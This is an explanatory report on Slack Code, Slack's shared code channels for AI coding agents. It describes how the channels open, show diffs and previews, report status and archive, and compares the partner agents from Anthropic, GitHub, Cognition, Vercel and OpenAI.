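# Slack Code: AI coding agents in shared team channels

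## What is Slack Code, and why did Slack build it?

Slack Code is a feature of Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, for working with AI coding agents in shared channels. Slack launched it on 20 August 2026. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in plain language, reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and returns finished changes. Most users work with an agent alone, in a window nobody else can see. In Slack Code, someone mentions the agent in a Slack conversation, and the agent opens a temporary channel for that one task, which Slack calls a code channel. Colleagues can read along there, redirect the agent, inspect its output and approve its changes. The channel archives itself when the work ends.

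Slack's launch blog post, *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), named five partner companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; Cognition, which makes Devin; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; GitHub, where many companies store their code; and Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. GitHub's agent is Copilot, and Vercel also has its own agent. ChatGPT was to follow the other four agents "soon". Slack charges nothing for the channels on any of its plans, but customers buy access to each agent separately, according to TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* (2026).

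### Channels, threads and the route of a code change

Slack organizes a company's conversations into channels, each for a team, project or subject. All members of a channel see the same messages and can search past ones. Many channels are open to anyone in the company, while others are invitation-only. Readers can reply to any message in a thread, which keeps the replies out of the channel's main flow. People can also send each other direct messages. To call on a colleague or an agent, they type the name after an @ sign, which Slack users call mentioning or tagging. According to an SQ Magazine figure cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), more than 42 million people used Slack each day in early 2025, and the software industry used it most.

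A coding agent works directly on a programmer's files, whereas an ordinary chatbot replies with text that the programmer then copies into a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can create files, restructure existing code, run tests and iterate on its own, which led SiliconANGLE to compare it to a junior engineer.

Code normally takes the same route into a product, whoever writes it. Companies keep their shared code, the codebase, in a repository, which also stores every earlier version. A programmer who wants to change something works on a branch, a parallel copy, so that half-finished edits cannot break anything for anyone else. The programmer saves the edits in batches called commits. Comparing the branch with the original produces a diff, a line-by-line view of what the change adds and removes. *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, Salesforce's announcement of Slack Code, shows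 a diff for a button on a web page. The old line sets a purple background, the new line below it sets a darker shade, and the line that makes the lettering white is unchanged.

The next step is the pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared codebase. Colleagues read the diff, automated tests run, and a reviewer approves the proposal or asks for corrections. Merging accepts the proposal, and everyone else then builds on the changed code. Agents can follow the same steps. *The Rise of Software Engineering Agents in Slack* (Justice, 2025), a survey of the agents available in Slack, described Copilot making commits, opening a draft pull request and waiting for a person to review it before the merge.

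Colleagues might therefore not see a mistaken idea in the first instruction until the pull request. Slack's case for Slack Code is mostly about the time between that instruction and the pull request.

### Agents in Slack before Slack Code

Coding agents reached Slack well before August 2026. On 8 December 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* (2025) introduced a research preview, an early public trial, in which people could give Claude Code tasks from a Slack conversation. When a user tagged Claude, it assessed whether the message was a coding task, gathered recent messages from the channel and thread, and chose a repository from those the user had already connected. It started a session on Claude Code's website and posted progress updates to the thread. When it finished, it posted one link to the full session and another for opening a pull request. Colleagues in the thread could see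 that work was under way, but the changes were on another site.

Three days later, Justice listed OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Copilot alongside Claude Code as agents that people could already call from Slack. In the same post, Justice wrote of "multiplayer" coding, Slack's term for several people working with the same agent in the same session. Salesforce also used the word in its comment on the Claude Code preview, describing multiplayer work "in shared channels and threads". The term therefore predates Slack Code by eight months, and at first it included work in threads.

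On 17 February 2026, Slack (2026) opened two data connections to all customers and partners, after a limited release that began in October. One, the Real-Time Search API, lets outside programs search a company's Slack messages. The other is a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Both respect the permissions that Slack already enforces. Slack reported that more than 50 partners were building on them and that use had grown 25-fold, but it did not give the starting figure, so the amount of use is unclear. The connections work for agents inside Slack and for agents with their own interfaces, so a programmer working alone in a terminal (the text window where many programmers run their tools) could now use an agent that read the team's discussions.

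TNW reported in May that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wanted coding inside Slack next. On 23 June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced Claude Tag, which replaced the earlier Claude app in Slack with one Claude per channel, shared by everyone in it. Claude Tag still delivered its results in a thread.

Slack Code followed in August, and Slack presented it partly as a response to what these companies were already doing. In the launch video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Slack Code Makes AI Coding a Shared Team Workflow (Full Transcript)*, Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, said that many partners already had agents coding in Slack and that Slack wanted one pattern to suit them all. A day after the launch, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of a fuller version of Copilot in Slack and described Slack Code as "a new type of channel designed for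 agents".

By that point, team members could already call an agent where their teammates could see it, and the agent could read the team's conversation. Slack Code added a separate channel for each task, which shows the diff or a working preview of the page.

### The case against the private tab

Slack's reasoning starts with a belief about people that long predates its agents. Before the launch, DeLanghe told LinearB that everything in Slack should be "open by default" and searchable, so that a new employee finds channels full of history instead of an empty inbox. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview about how Slack works with agents, she says agents also need the conversation around a piece of work as context to be useful.

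According to Steigman and Bowman, agents have pulled people back into working in private. Someone opens a private tab, prompts an agent and builds alone. The rest of the team hears about it afterwards, too late to push back, catch a wrong assumption or add something only they knew. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove a step from a checkout page because it looks redundant, but a colleague in customer support knows that one large client depends on it. The colleague could point this out after the first message if the session were open, but in a private session the agent keeps building around the mistake.

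The simplest remedy, running the agent in a thread as Claude Code and Claude Tag did, works poorly for long sessions. Slack's engineers found that these sessions made threads "cramped and noisy", Steigman and Bowman write. An agent on a long job posts plans, questions, progress notes and several versions of its output, and in a thread these all appear in one column, mixed with everyone's replies. Slack (2026) tells developers that a thread suits a question and an answer, while a change that needs a prototype and several revisions needs more than a single response. In *Slack Code*, a post for developers six days after the launch, Hernandez (2026) reserves threads for short, focused exchanges and moves longer work to code channels. A code channel is meant to be as visible to the team as a thread and to have as much room as a private tab.

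Rob Seaman, the executive vice president who runs Slack, argued in the launch video that shared sessions leave a record that later agents and employees can draw on, so they benefit the whole company, while private use helps only individuals. He also said that code is "no longer the bottleneck" at a press briefing covered in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026). In this view, the scarce resources are now ideas and judgment, which anyone in a company's Slack can supply. Salesforce gives the example of a product manager who spots a bug report, asks an agent for a fix and brings in an engineer to check the diff before the merge, without a ticket or a meeting.

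### What Slack observed and what it is selling

Bowman and Katie Steigman, a vice president of product at Slack, say that Slack built code channels out of "sheer necessity" for its own team, after its engineers had experienced both crowded threads and work moving into private tabs. They relay one engineer's remark that small bugs used to get filed away and forgotten, and that he now deals with them immediately in a side conversation. Steigman also says in the launch video that the team used code channels to build Slack Code. The launch post reports that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day, but it doesn't compare them with the same jobs done in private.

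All of this comes from a company describing its own product, and nobody has published a count of the noisy threads. The complaint about threads is still fairly believable, because threads are Slack's own feature and Salesforce was promoting them in December for exactly this kind of work. The company has little reason to invent a fault in them, except to justify launching something new.

The claim about wrong assumptions has less evidence behind it. Neither the launch post nor Salesforce's announcement describes a mistake that a colleague caught in a code channel and would otherwise have missed. The closest example is the demonstration in the launch video, where Steigman and a colleague from marketing ask Slack's internal coding agent, Spec, for Halloween colour themes. The colleague dislikes a pairing of green and orange, and Spec changes it. Steigman then asks for a pull request and tags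 an engineering lead, who has Spec revise the code. According to GoTranscript's text, Steigman ends this part by explaining that she would go to GitHub to merge the change, but she doesn't do it. Working together early helped with the colours, but the engineer joined only at the pull request, when a reviewer would have joined even if the other two had worked in a private tab.

A pull request already exposes private work before it ships, so a team with proper reviews has its say before the merge. When Slack complains that the team finds out "after the fact", it means after the code has been drafted, and its complaint is about timing. If an agent works for an hour on a false premise, little is lost as long as the reviewer notices. But a finished diff may give no hint of what the author assumed, and the person who knows better, such as a colleague in customer support, may never be asked to read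 it. That is a sensible reason to let people in earlier, but Slack has offered no cases to show that it holds in practice.

Salesforce overstates the complaint when its announcement describes private coding as "a private conversation, with no context". The connections that Slack opened in February are meant to give outside agents that context, so an agent in a private session can now use Slack messages even though no colleagues are taking part.

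Other parts are plainly advertising. Salesforce says that the most innovative companies worked this out early and that teams on Slack Code will "build things no one else can", but it offers no measurements for either claim. Seaman does describe something he has seen. He says in the launch video that a room of executives "generally goes quiet" when asked what measurable productivity they have gained from AI. This is evidence that customers are disappointed or have not measured their gains, but it does not show that private tabs are the cause.

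The full contrast between open work and private tabs dates from the launch on 20 August 2026. Slack (2026) repeated it in a monthly round-up of new features on 31 August, saying that AI "shouldn't be something you do alone in a tab". DeLanghe took it further in a podcast interview on 2 September. According to the host's summary, *Slack Wants to Be the Context Harness for Code* (Bronsdon, 2026), the conversation covered how coding alone in a terminal with an "army of Claudes" reinforces a person's bias, and how a team's culture determines whether several people steering one agent converge or split. DeLanghe also acknowledged that Slack's search, which uses recency and engagement to find useful context, is not always good at determining what is correct. This matters for Seaman's claim about the accumulating record, because a mistaken message that drew many recent replies could rank well for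 the next agent too.

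## What happens in a code channel, from first message to archive?

Slack's launch video shows most of a code channel's life through one small job, in which Spec, Slack's internal agent, designed Halloween themes for the company's product and marketing staff. GoTranscript's machine-generated transcript of the video garbles names (Claude becomes "Cloud"), but the order of events is clear. The demonstration stops before the merge and doesn't show how a channel ends, which Slack's help guides cover.

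### Opening the channel

The demonstration starts in a project channel where members are discussing seasonal themes, which customers liked the year before. Slack's vice president of product marketing mentions Spec there, and Spec creates a code channel for the job.

Mentioning the agent doesn't always create a code channel. Hernandez tells developers that the agent decides when a task deserves one, so a quick question may just get a reply in the thread. In its guide to code channels, Slack advises users to mention the agent, say that they want a code channel and then describe the job. The agent must already belong to the conversation, so someone may have to add it first.

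Desktop users can also start a code channel without a conversation. In the Agents & tools tab, called the Agents tab in some launch material, they open the list of code channels, click New, pick an agent, set the channel to public or private, and describe the task. Slack explains this method in a separate guide to agents, where the phone instructions cover only mentioning the agent. Because no conversation precedes the channel, the written prompt matters more.

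The agent names the channel after the request. In an illustration on Slack's product page, a complaint about a button in dark mode leads to a session called #bug-button-darkmode.

The sources are less clear about how much of the earlier conversation carries over into the code channel. In the Halloween demonstration, Spec brings in the files the team had shared and the discussion so far. In Vercel's part of the same video, the narrator mentions only the original message. Hernandez writes that the agent preserves the original conversation and carries its context forward, but doesn't give a number of messages or a cut-off date. If the team settled a relevant question weeks ago or in another channel, it is safer to repeat the answer in the code channel.

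The agent posts a link to the code channel in the original conversation, and the new session links back to that conversation so that people who join later can find out why the work began. The code channel also sends updates to the message that started it. Other members of the Halloween project channel could therefore learn that the palettes were ready, and only those interested in the exact colors would need to open the code channel. Slack does not say whether replies in the original conversation reach the code channel, so the code channel is the safer place to correct the agent.

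### Who gets in, and who invites them

Steigman and Bowman write that a code channel "pulls in anyone on your team". This could mean that the agent adds colleagues, that members invite them, or that they are free to join. The launch video has an example of each.

Anyone in the company can join a public code channel, like any other public channel. In Vercel's demonstration, a teammate joins one while the agent is investigating a fault. Members of the conversation where the request was made can join a private code channel. If the request came up in a channel with 300 members, all 300 may join, but if it came up in a direct message between two people, only those two can join at first. Anyone already in a code channel can add more people and other agents.

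People who open a code channel by hand choose Public or Private in a form. Slack's instructions for opening one by mentioning an agent don't include that choice, so the form is the surer way to get a private channel. The creator presumably then has to invite people, because the channel didn't start from a conversation whose members could join. Guests, who are outsiders with limited accounts in a company's Slack, cannot use agents.

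In the simplest case, one colleague invites another. Steigman tags the engineering lead when the Halloween theme needs a technical check, and Cognition's presenter adds a designer partway through a job.

Slack says less about agents inviting people. The marketing executive says Spec had "already started to bring all of the right people in", including Steigman, but does not explain how Spec identified them. Slack customized Spec for its own codebase, and its guide to code channels describes members adding people but does not mention the agent doing so. Automatic invitations therefore seem to be something a particular agent may do rather than a fixed part of the product. Abdullahi (2026), however, presented them as part of the normal sequence when covering the launch for TechRepublic.

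This matters for Slack's argument about wrong assumptions. The customer-support colleague who knows why a checkout step exists could join a public channel, but they would still have to notice the update, or someone would have to think of inviting them.

### What the agent puts in the channel

Conversation in a code channel works as it does in any other Slack channel, including threads. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, says in the launch video that a team can now discuss design, system architecture and optimization in separate threads within one code channel.

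Artifacts appear alongside the conversation. In a press release, Salesforce (2026) describes four tabs for the discussion, the agent's plan, the diff and a live preview. What users see may differ, because Slack warns that the names and contents of artifacts vary by agent. For developers, Slack lists diffs, canvases, HTML previews and Block Kit views. Its user guide replaces Block Kit views with a list of files and links that people have shared in the channel.

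A programmer checks the work in the diff. In the sample on Slack's product page, a line at the top gives the size of the change (one commit, three files, 12 lines added and 9 removed). To comment on a line, a person clicks the plus sign beside it and writes. The comment then moves to the message field, where the person can edit it before sending it to the channel.

A reviewer can also collect several comments with "Add to review" and submit them in one message, so the agent has them all before it starts revising. Suppose the engineering lead had found that Spec had written a colour directly into the code on one line and left out dark mode on another. If the lead sent the comments separately, Spec might begin revising after the first and have to start again after the second. In the video, the lead just asks Spec for updates in a message.

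These comments are Slack messages, and Slack does not describe them as a formal pull request review. A company whose repository requires a recorded approval will probably still need one in the repository.

A canvas is a document built into Slack that several people can edit. Agents use it for explanations, research notes and plans. In Vercel's demonstration, the agent writes an incident report that the team can then edit. Slack also suggests code channels for work without code, such as writing a marketing plan or marking up a legal contract, and a canvas would suit both.

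Readers should still compare a canvas with the diff. Salesforce's announcement includes a sample canvas about a button that is hard to read. The canvas calls the button's background pink in one paragraph and yellow in the next, while the diff beside it replaces one purple with another. The sample is only an illustration, and presumably nobody checked it closely, but a canvas is free text, so an agent could make the same sort of mistake in a real one.

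The HTML preview is probably the most useful artifact for people who don't read code. Spec first produces a set of palettes, but the marketing executive can't easily tell from them how a theme would look in Slack, so she asks for a mock-up. Spec applies the palettes to Slack's design system, the company's standard set of interface parts, and the result appears beside the conversation. She asks for more orange, and Spec changes the mock-up while she watches. Hernandez points out that someone without access to the development environment can review a prototype this way and leave any step that needs special credentials to authorized colleagues.

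A preview may not be working software. The mock-up here could show whether the colours looked right, but not whether the theme worked inside Slack. Once the engineering lead is satisfied, Steigman points out a link to a testing environment, a running development copy of Slack. The marketing executive tries it in her browser and sees the "pumpkin patch" theme working there.

Block Kit is Slack's toolkit for building interactive elements, such as buttons and menus, into its interface. Hernandez says it can add controls, structured views of data and custom displays to code channels. People can then click to choose an option or approve a plan instead of writing a message. In the launch video, Vercel's agent has a similar display, a dashboard with a running summary, a timeline of the investigation and a to-do list, though the narrator doesn't say what it was built with.

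Shortcuts, which Slack calls quick actions, may also appear above the message field. They can create a pull request, open the code in another tool or link to help pages. Steigman instead asks Spec for the pull request in plain language.

### Following the agent and stopping it

Each code channel shows a status in the sidebar and in the Agents & tools tab, so someone running several jobs can see which ones are waiting for an answer. Slack defines six statuses. The presenters do not discuss them in the video, so the table pairs each one with a point in the Halloween job where it would apply.

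| Status | Meaning | When it would fit the Halloween job |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is producing a response or an artifact | Spec is building the mock-up |
| Idle | The agent is not active and is ready for a request | The mock-up is ready and nobody has replied yet |
| Needs attention | The agent cannot continue until someone answers or acts | Spec needs the team to choose a palette |
| Done | The work is complete | Spec has made the engineering lead's corrections |
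| Inactive | Neither the agent nor the members have been active for a set time | The team puts the theme aside for a few weeks |
| Archived | Members can read and search the messages but cannot send messages or prompts | The theme has shipped and Spec has archived the channel |

The agent sets the status, so Done is the agent's own assessment of its work. Spec could reasonably have reported Done when it opened the pull request, but the engineering lead still wanted changes after that. The sidebar shows that the agent has stopped working, but people have to open the channel to find out whether the result is good.

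While an agent is working, a desktop user can point at the "Working…" badge above the message field and click Stop. Slack says this pauses the response so that the person can enter a new prompt. Salesforce says anyone in the channel can "pause, redirect, or stop the agent", but Slack's instructions for code channels describe only one button. To redirect the agent, a person stops it and writes a different instruction. Nuñez reports that the Agents tab also has a stop button.

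Slack doesn't say that stopping an agent undoes anything. Edits the agent has already saved to its branch presumably stay there until someone asks to have them removed, and the channel stays open. Nobody needs the stop button in the Halloween demonstration, because the marketing executive waits for the mock-up before she asks for more orange. She could have used it to stop Spec immediately if it had started applying a palette she had already rejected to every screen in Slack.

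### Archived, closed or just out of the sidebar

News coverage of the launch tended to mention only one way a code channel can end. Abdullahi, for instance, reported that the channel archives automatically when the work is finished. Slack's guide also describes two endings that don't archive the channel, in which a user closes it or Slack removes it from the sidebar after a week without activity.

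Once a code channel is archived, no one can post in it or prompt the agent, but members can still read and search it. Salesforce writes that the channel "archives itself", while Hernandez writes that the agent archives it once the work is complete. According to Slack's product page, an agent may first write up the fix in a canvas and send the team a last update.

People can also archive a code channel. Slack's usual archiving rules appear to apply, since the Japanese version of its guide to code channels links the word "archive" to the general instructions for archiving channels. By default, most members can archive any channel they belong to, according to Slack's *Archive or delete a channel*, though a company can restrict this. Anyone who archives a channel too early can find it in the directory and unarchive it, and Slack restores the channel with its members. Whether the agent can then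 resume its old session probably depends on the agent. Deleting a channel permanently erases its messages.

The same page promises a retained, searchable history of archived channels only on paid subscriptions. Slack Code is also available on the free plan, so a team on that plan shouldn't rely on its old code channels as a permanent record, even though Salesforce's announcement says the history stays "fully searchable".

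Closing a code channel only removes it from the sidebar of the person who clicks the close icon. The channel stays open, colleagues can keep using it, and an agent in the middle of a task presumably keeps working. After seven days without activity, Slack removes the channel from the sidebar automatically. Slack also has an Inactive status that begins after "a set amount of time", but it does not say whether this is the same seven days.

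Slack adds to the confusion by using "close" in a second sense. It tells developers in a notice that the agent closes the session when the work is complete, and it says on the product page that the agent "closes the channel". A user who reads these and then clicks the close icon could easily think the job is over for everyone.

After the filmed demo, the Halloween channel could have been left open or archived. If the team had left it open, it would have dropped out of their sidebars after a week, but anyone who found it could still have asked Spec for a different shade of orange. If Spec had treated the pull request as the end of the job and archived the channel, someone would have had to unarchive it before asking for the same change. The theme would not have reached customers in either case. Archiving a Slack channel does not merge anything, so an archived code channel does not prove that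 the change shipped.

### The developer interfaces and the rollout

An agent operates its code channel through Slack's application programming interfaces (APIs), which are commands that other programs can use. Slack notifies the agent's software of an event, such as a mention. If the software determines that the task merits a channel, it creates one from the existing conversation and carries over the context. It then sends progress messages, publishes artifacts, changes the status and eventually archives the channel. Slack displays all this and controls who can join.

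Slack provides the channel, the diff view and the list of statuses, while the agent's developer decides when a channel opens, how much the agent reports and when the job counts as finished. Slack therefore often qualifies its descriptions with "may" or "usually".

Slack apps ask for specific permissions, called scopes. Slack introduced the scope code.channels:manage, which lets an agent create and manage code channels, and placed it under assistant:write, a broader scope for agents. Because code.channels:manage covers only the channel, an agent needs separate access to the company's repository before it can change any code.

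On 26 August 2026 these APIs were in beta and limited to select partners. Hernandez wrote that Slack was working to make them more widely available "soon", and Salesforce had made a similar promise at the launch. Slack does not appear to have announced general availability by early December. Its undated guide to code channels still describes wider access as a future step and says that only supported agents can work in the channels.

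The Halloween demonstration is a little misleading. Steigman introduces it by telling viewers that they can bring their own models and agents to Slack and "can also build your own". That is true of Slack agents in general, but Spec is an internal Slack tool. Under the August beta, a customer outside the partner group could not have built an agent that opened a code channel as Spec does.

Everyone else chose from the approved agents, and the launch material was inconsistent about whether ChatGPT was already one of them. Steigman and Bowman invite readers to mention ChatGPT and watch a code channel appear, but at the end of the same post they describe ChatGPT as "available soon". Salesforce's press release five days later listed it among the agents that teams could use, without that qualification. The product page and the Japanese guide name only the other four agents.

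The feature also reached customers in stages. Salesforce announced it for every Slack plan, but Slack says in its guide that it is "rolling out gradually", and warned in its August release notes that new features might depend on the rollout schedule, the plan or additional licences. A team with an eligible plan and a paid Claude account could therefore have asked for a code channel in late August and received only a reply in a thread.

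## How do the partner companies' agents differ?

Each partner decides how its agent behaves in a code channel, so two teams with the same bug report can have quite different experiences of Slack Code if they pay for different agents.

Much of what is public about these differences comes from the launch video, in which GitHub, Cognition and Vercel each gave a staged demonstration of their own agent. Each company chose its own task and narrated a recording that skips most of the waiting. The video is decent evidence of what an agent posts and in what order, but very little evidence of how often it gets the answer right. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no demonstration, so the best evidence for Claude and ChatGPT is in announcements and help pages.

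### Claude Tag and Claude Code

Anthropic's agent in code channels is Claude Tag. An administrator chooses which channels it may join and which tools it may use there, and anyone in those channels can start it by typing @Claude and a request. According to Steigman and Bowman, Claude Tag opens a code channel when a user asks for one and keeps a summary of its progress in the original thread, so people can tell whether they need to join the code channel and help. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of Claude product, says in Salesforce's announcement that the team can review the diff and see a live HTML preview in the channel. Slack is less specific about how the finished work is delivered. Its launch post says the team and Claude Tag "ship changes together", which presumably means a pull request that a person merges.

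Anthropic designed Claude Tag to remember relevant information from its channels, so people don't have to explain the project again with every request. It can also schedule tasks for itself and continue a project for hours or days. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement where the code runs. Multi-day work presumably runs on remote machines, since an employee's laptop would be asleep for much of that time.

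Claude Tag mostly responds when someone mentions it, but a company can also turn on what Anthropic calls "ambient" behavior. Claude then posts updates that people may need and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet. In all of Anthropic's examples, Claude gives reminders or information rather than writing code that nobody requested.

In their launch coverage, Nuñez and Techzine called Anthropic's agent Claude Code, while Salesforce mentioned both Claude Code and Claude Tag. Claude Code is the older product, which people also use outside Slack. Judging by Anthropic's documentation, the version that came to Slack in December 2025 was essentially a personal tool that reported back in public. Each session ran under the requester's account and counted against their usage limits. It worked only with GitHub repositories, and each session could open one pull request. If Claude mistook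 a coding task for an ordinary question or picked the wrong repository, the requester could correct it with a button.

Claude Tag turned this personal arrangement into a shared one, and Anthropic calls it the beginning of "an evolution of Claude Code". Claude Tag is the agent that opens code channels, although the reporters named a related product.

The difference matters mainly to buyers. The December version worked with Anthropic's Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in beta for Team and Enterprise customers only, and administrators can set spending limits for the whole organization and for each channel. A programmer with a Pro subscription who reads that Slack Code supports "Claude Code" could reasonably expect to use it, but their company would need a Team or Enterprise plan.

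### GitHub Copilot

Copilot works in Slack through GitHub's Slack app, so people call it by typing @GitHub in a channel, thread or direct message. GitHub runs the work in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can change and test code without affecting the live product. Copilot can also sort bug reports, answer questions about recent activity, and create or update issues, which are GitHub's records of bugs and planned work.

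Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, demonstrated Copilot with a fitness app that shows some customers a waitlist position of zero. Customers apparently think this means they have a confirmed place in the yoga class. In the demonstration, Rodriguez reports the problem in a Slack channel, and a colleague named Megan asks GitHub to investigate. Copilot opens a code channel, connects it to the repository and traces the number from the server's response to the customer's screen. It finds that the server and the app's offline fallback both deliberately count from zero, as programmers often do when numbering lists.

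Megan then asks Copilot to run the app and show the result, and it posts a screenshot. Rodriguez likes it but also asks for the length of the waitlist, because a customer should know if a hundred people are waiting. Copilot continues on the same branch and opens a pull request, which Megan merges.

In GoTranscript's text of the video, the whole job takes a couple of minutes, and Rodriguez doesn't mention any review between the pull request and the merge. The example is still useful because the code worked as its programmers intended. Somebody had to point out that the result confused customers, and that person didn't need to know anything about the code.

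Outside the demonstration, Copilot also returns its work as a pull request and posts a link in the conversation. A programmer can continue working on the pull request in a terminal, the Copilot app or a code editor. Repository administrators can require an additional approval for pull requests from Copilot.

GitHub released this version as a public preview for organizations on its Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise plans. Sessions draw on the usage those customers already pay for. An administrator must first enable GitHub's policy for cloud agents and install or upgrade the Slack app, and users must link their GitHub accounts.

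### Devin

Cognition's Devin can start work without being mentioned. Jeff Wang, Cognition's president of new enterprise, begins the demonstration in an engineering channel "where Devin is watching". When someone posts a problem it could help with, Devin starts work and replies in a thread.

UC Today reported the opposite, that Devin stays quiet until someone tags it. The mistake probably comes from Slack's launch post, where Steigman and Bowman write that Devin "responds when needed and stays quiet otherwise". That sentence is about Devin not answering every message, which Wang also praises in the video. He also tells Salesforce that Devin responds in Slack "autonomously". His demonstration is the better evidence, although it covers only a channel that Cognition had set Devin to watch. A team could presumably keep Devin out of a channel, or have it wait there for a mention.

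In the video, Devin creates a ticket to track the problem, although Slack promised Cognition's users "No ticket, no queue" in its launch post. Devin returns with a pull request and a video of the fix. It also tags the code owner, the person responsible for that part of the codebase. Wang had given reporters a similar demonstration before the launch, in which Devin first acknowledged the message with an emoji, according to Nuñez.

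Devin can run the recorded test because it has its own computer in the cloud. It starts the app, opens it in Chrome and tries the feature with the browser's developer tools. Wang says Devin can also set up any other infrastructure that an app needs for a full test. A reviewer who would otherwise have to download the branch and run it can watch the video first. Wang says only that the team can be "more confident" that Devin has done "a lot of the work correctly". This caution is sensible because the same agent wrote and tested the code, so a case it overlooked while writing could also be missing from the video.

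Devin moves a job from a thread to a code channel when the task becomes big enough. The channel shows Devin's status, actions and pull requests, with a link to the cloud session pinned at the top. Code changes, plans, screenshots and videos appear as artifacts. In the launch video, Wang adds a designer, Joseph, who could have started several more Devin sessions to compare prototypes but already has a design ready. In the press demonstration, the designer added a file from the design program Figma to the channel mid-task, and Devin incorporated it. At the end of the launch video, Wang asks Devin to order the team's usual bubble tea through DoorDash, to show that Devin has the same tools in Slack as on Cognition's own service.

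Wang announced in the video that code channels were live for Devin that day. Slack and Salesforce require only that a customer have access to Devin and don't specify a plan, so a team has to settle the plan and price with Cognition.

### Vercel's agent

In Vercel's demonstration, a narrator asks the company's agent to investigate a bug on Vercel's own website "using code channels". The agent creates a public code channel and starts a dashboard beside the conversation. A colleague joins, as does the app for Notion, a note-taking service, though the narrator gives the app no task. The agent then provides a diagnosis and a screenshot of the bug.

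The agent waits to start on the repair until the narrator chooses a command called "implement fix" from the dashboard. It then proposes a plan, and after the narrator clicks to approve it, the agent writes the change and the diff appears in the channel. The team therefore makes two decisions before the agent writes any code, while Copilot in GitHub's video goes from the investigation to a fix with no separate approval.

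Brian then asks for a screenshot of the preview deployment, a temporary copy of the site that runs the changed code at its own address so people can try the change before customers get it. Steigman and Bowman write that the agent posts a link to such a copy in the thread. Another tab shows that the deployment has finished and the pull request has passed its automated checks. The narrator says the site is rendering correctly again and has the agent write the incident report.

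The video's narrator never explains what the fault was, so a viewer can't judge whether the diagnosis was difficult or even correct. The narrator also never mentions a merge. The screenshot that Brian requests is of the preview copy, and visitors to the real site may still have been experiencing the incident when the agent wrote its report.

The sequence still suits Vercel well because the company hosts websites. Its agent can show a change on the same kind of system that will later deliver it to the public, which is closer to the finished product than an HTML mock-up. Vercel's presenters don't mention where the agent itself runs, and Slack and Salesforce don't name a particular plan for it, just as they don't for Devin.

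### ChatGPT's uncertain place

The launch material was inconsistent about whether ChatGPT was ready. Salesforce called it a founding partner, but Hernandez still described it as "available soon" on 26 August. Constantin (2026) highlighted the founding-partner claim in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*. On 31 August, Slack's monthly round-up (2026) listed ChatGPT among the agents that open a code channel when someone tags them.

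Some of this is consistent, since a company can be a founding partner while its agent is still in development. Salesforce wrote that the partners were "already developing in and for Slack Code". But a customer who tagged ChatGPT in August because of the round-up probably would not have got a code channel.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced that ChatGPT Enterprise customers could mention @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The entry covers questions, summaries and drafts, but neither it nor any other entry up to 26 October mentions code channels.

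The help pages from late November also give no indication that ChatGPT works in code channels. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* covers channels, threads and direct messages, but not code channels. Slack's *ChatGPT*, the app's page in the Slack Marketplace, says that replies "stay in the thread". OpenAI's *Connected apps*, an index of help articles, has separate entries for @ChatGPT, a second app called ChatGPT Agents, and searching Slack from ChatGPT, but nothing on code channels.

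Neither company appears to have published when ChatGPT began working in code channels, probably because it had not done so by early December 2026, at least for customers in general. Help pages can lag behind a product, though, and OpenAI may be testing the feature with a few companies. A team that depends on the feature can check by asking @ChatGPT for a code channel before planning around one.

Outside code channels, ChatGPT can already write code from Slack. Once someone adds it to a channel and mentions it there, it makes the requested change in a cloud environment and replies in the thread, where teammates can ask for corrections. It uses an account that the company sets up for it, and it doesn't respond to guests or work in channels shared with other companies. At launch it had no memory, so users had to include in each request any background missing from the conversation and connected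 tools. Slack's Marketplace page lists the app as included in the ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans.

OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) introduced a coding agent in Slack on 6 October 2025, well before Slack Code and two months before Anthropic's preview. According to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack*, when someone mentions @Codex, it reacts with an eyes emoji, chooses a cloud environment and posts a link to the task. When it finishes, it posts the completed task and sometimes an answer. Because answers often contain sensitive information, administrators on the Enterprise plan can turn them off, leaving only a link in the thread. Programmers on the individual Plus and Pro plans can also give Codex tasks from Slack, but their colleagues will see much less of the work than in a code channel.

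### What has changed since August

Few of the partners have announced anything new about code channels since the launch. GitHub opened its public preview the next day, and OpenAI released @ChatGPT nearly six weeks after the launch. Claude Tag launched as a beta in June, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that the beta has ended. Cognition and Vercel don't seem to have announced changes to the versions they showed in August.

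Slack also doesn't appear to have approved a sixth partner. In its guide to code channels, Slack still promises additional apps "in the future".

On the day of the launch, Salesforce also introduced Add to Slack, which installs agents from services such as Lovable, n8n, LangChain, ChatGPT and Vercel in a few clicks. An agent installed this way can answer messages and take requests, but it still needs Slack's approval before it can create a code channel.

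### Agents that wait and agents that volunteer

| Agent | What starts it | Where its code runs | What it shows and hands back | Paid plan | Code channels, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | A mention; optional unprompted updates | Not stated, presumably a remote machine | Diff, HTML preview, summary in the original thread | Claude Team or Enterprise | Yes; Claude Tag launched as a beta |
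| GitHub Copilot | A mention of @GitHub | Cloud sandbox | Plan, diff, previews, pull request | Copilot Business or Enterprise | Yes, in public preview |
| Devin | A mention, or a message in a channel it watches | Its own cloud machine | Diff, screenshots, recorded test, pull request | Access to Devin; plan not stated | Yes |
| Vercel's agent | A request to the agent | Not stated; changes run in a preview deployment | Dashboard, diff, live preview, incident report | Access to the agent; plan not stated | Yes |
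| ChatGPT | A mention | Cloud environment | Replies in a thread | ChatGPT Business or Enterprise | No confirmed date |

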